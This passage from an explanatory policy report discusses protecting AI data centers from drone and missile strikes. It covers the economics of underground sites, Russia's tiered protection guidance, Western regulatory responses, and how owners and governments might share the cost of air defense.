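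Burying a whole AI site is hard to justify on cost alone. A bunker costs about twice as much to build as an ordinary facility. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt. If burial doubled that, the total cost per gigawatt would rise from $38 billion to $50 billion. The extra $12 billion would protect $26 billion of servers and networks. Counting only that equipment, burial would pay for itself if it cut the chance of losing the equipment by more than 46 percentage points over the site's life. Few places face such a risk, even in a war, and the equipment loses value every year.

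An attack could still stop the buried machines, because much of their cooling and power equipment would stay on the surface. Spare cooling and power, which the UAE is also likely to add, would address that weakness more directly than deeper tunnels.

The mountain plan makes more sense because it covers only part of the project. Storage for backups, model weights and military records needs little space and produces little heat compared with a hall of GPUs. An owner who buries the data and leaves most of the chips above ground protects the irreplaceable part of the project at a small share of the cost.

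### Russia's three tiers

In October 2026 Russia's digital ministry issued guidance on protecting data centers from drones. It covers planned, unfinished and working sites, regardless of who owns them. The ministry has not published the full text, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026), so most of what is known comes from Kommersant, which examined it. The guidance sorts critical data centers by what would happen if they stopped working.

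| Tier | Effect of an outage | Preferred building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Could disrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more | Underground, in rock or a bunker |
| K2 | Could disrupt important regional or industry systems for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3 | Serious losses for particular organizations, without large effects on the state | Ordinary building |

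SecurityLab reports that existing sites should become harder to see from the air and add barriers, nets, sensors and electronic defenses. Stronger structures should shield the computer halls, power and cooling from fragments and blast, because a drone that misses the roof can still wreck a nearby chiller. Companies should also spread their data and computing over distant sites. A joint situation center would link operators with the military and the emergency services.

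Ranking sites by the effect of an outage is a sound way to spend a limited budget, because the sites whose loss would do the most harm get the most protection. The time limits are less useful, because they suit server faults, which may last one hour or four, better than a fire that puts a site out of service for months. After a serious strike, every data center exceeds both limits, so its tier depends entirely on who was using it.

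A landlord may not know which of its tenants' customers provide an essential service, and the tenants may change every month. Yandex's sites were commercial, which might suggest K3, but two federal systems, for veterinary oversight and for tracing pesticides, went into emergency mode after the third strike. The agency responsible for them blamed a power cut in the region.

The guidance also advises builders to consider the distance from borders, airfields, energy facilities and major roads. Building away from these places is sensible protection against drones aimed at them, but a large AI site needs to be close to a strong power supply. Owners who follow the advice will need longer power lines, which are easy to cut.

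Nobody can rebuild quickly. Andrei Guk, who runs the data center operator OBIT, told Russian media that small container-based sites take 6 to 12 months to set up. These could help a company keep its most important services running, but could not replace a 63-megawatt site.

### What other governments have done

The US government has responded mostly by talking to data center owners. The FBI increased its contacts with data center companies about physical and digital threats, and its Northern Virginia office deals regularly with members of an industry group that shares information about attacks, according to Bloomberg Government. The federal cyber agency CISA had planned to study how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare. The study would help to decide which sites need the most protection, but a partial government shutdown stopped the work.

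On April 29, 2026, experts told a House Homeland Security subcommittee that the government should do more to recognize and prevent attacks on data centers. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that the resilience of data centers deserved as much attention as the debates over building them. The hearing imposed no requirements, and the administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules for these sites. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for a single federal framework that would make data centers easier to build and also update security standards. Those aims may conflict, since the fastest way to build is often to put off adding walls and spare equipment.

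*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to treat data centers as critical infrastructure, spread them geographically and stop treating their security as only a cyber problem. Critical-infrastructure status can bring warnings from intelligence agencies, a place in emergency plans and priority for scarce parts, but it doesn't provide air defenses. Its value depends on the duties and money that come with it.

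Britain has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, and in April 2026 it was considering new cybersecurity requirements for them. The European Union already has binding rules under its NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024. The directive requires data center providers to manage risks to their systems, including physical ones, and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Rules like these can make owners keep backups and test their recovery plans, but they were not designed to protect against missiles, which could still destroy a site that complied with all of them.

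### Who should pay for air defense

Companies say, correctly, that they can't defend themselves against an army. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that technology companies "do not have their own armies or air defenses" and can't match a state's intelligence services. In much of the world they may not legally shoot anything down. They are also being attacked partly because of their governments' wars.

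Air defense is a public good because one owner's protection also covers the neighbors. Suppose a regional network of radars and interceptors costs 100 a year and would save a data center 60, a refinery 50 and an airport 40. Together they would save 150, so the network is worth building, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for the others. A government can solve this by building the network and charging everyone it protects.

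The argument for making companies contribute is that they choose where to build. If taxpayers defend every site for free, a company has less reason to avoid a cheap plot near a border or an air base. Defending an AI campus worth tens of billions of dollars would also take many interceptors that could otherwise protect homes and hospitals. In the example, charges proportional to benefit would be 40 for the data center, 33 for the refinery and 27 for the airport. A company that builds a new site in an exposed place could pay more.

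Russia has so far split the cost of protection between operators and the state without deciding who should pay in principle. Operators have to budget for physical protection themselves, while the state offers cheap loans and works on defenses with the military, according to Kommersant. In the UAE, three of Reuters' sources said the new design included interceptors and jamming equipment, but Reuters does not say who would buy or operate them.

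The fairest way for owners and governments to split the cost of defense is probably according to what each can control. Owners should pay for walls, nets, spare parts and distant copies, which mainly protect their own property and are legal almost everywhere. Governments should run the radars and interceptors, because these cover whole regions and involve decisions about using force, and should recover part of the cost from the sites that benefit most. No government has published what it costs to defend a data center against air attack or how often the defense works, so it is hard to say how large that part should be.
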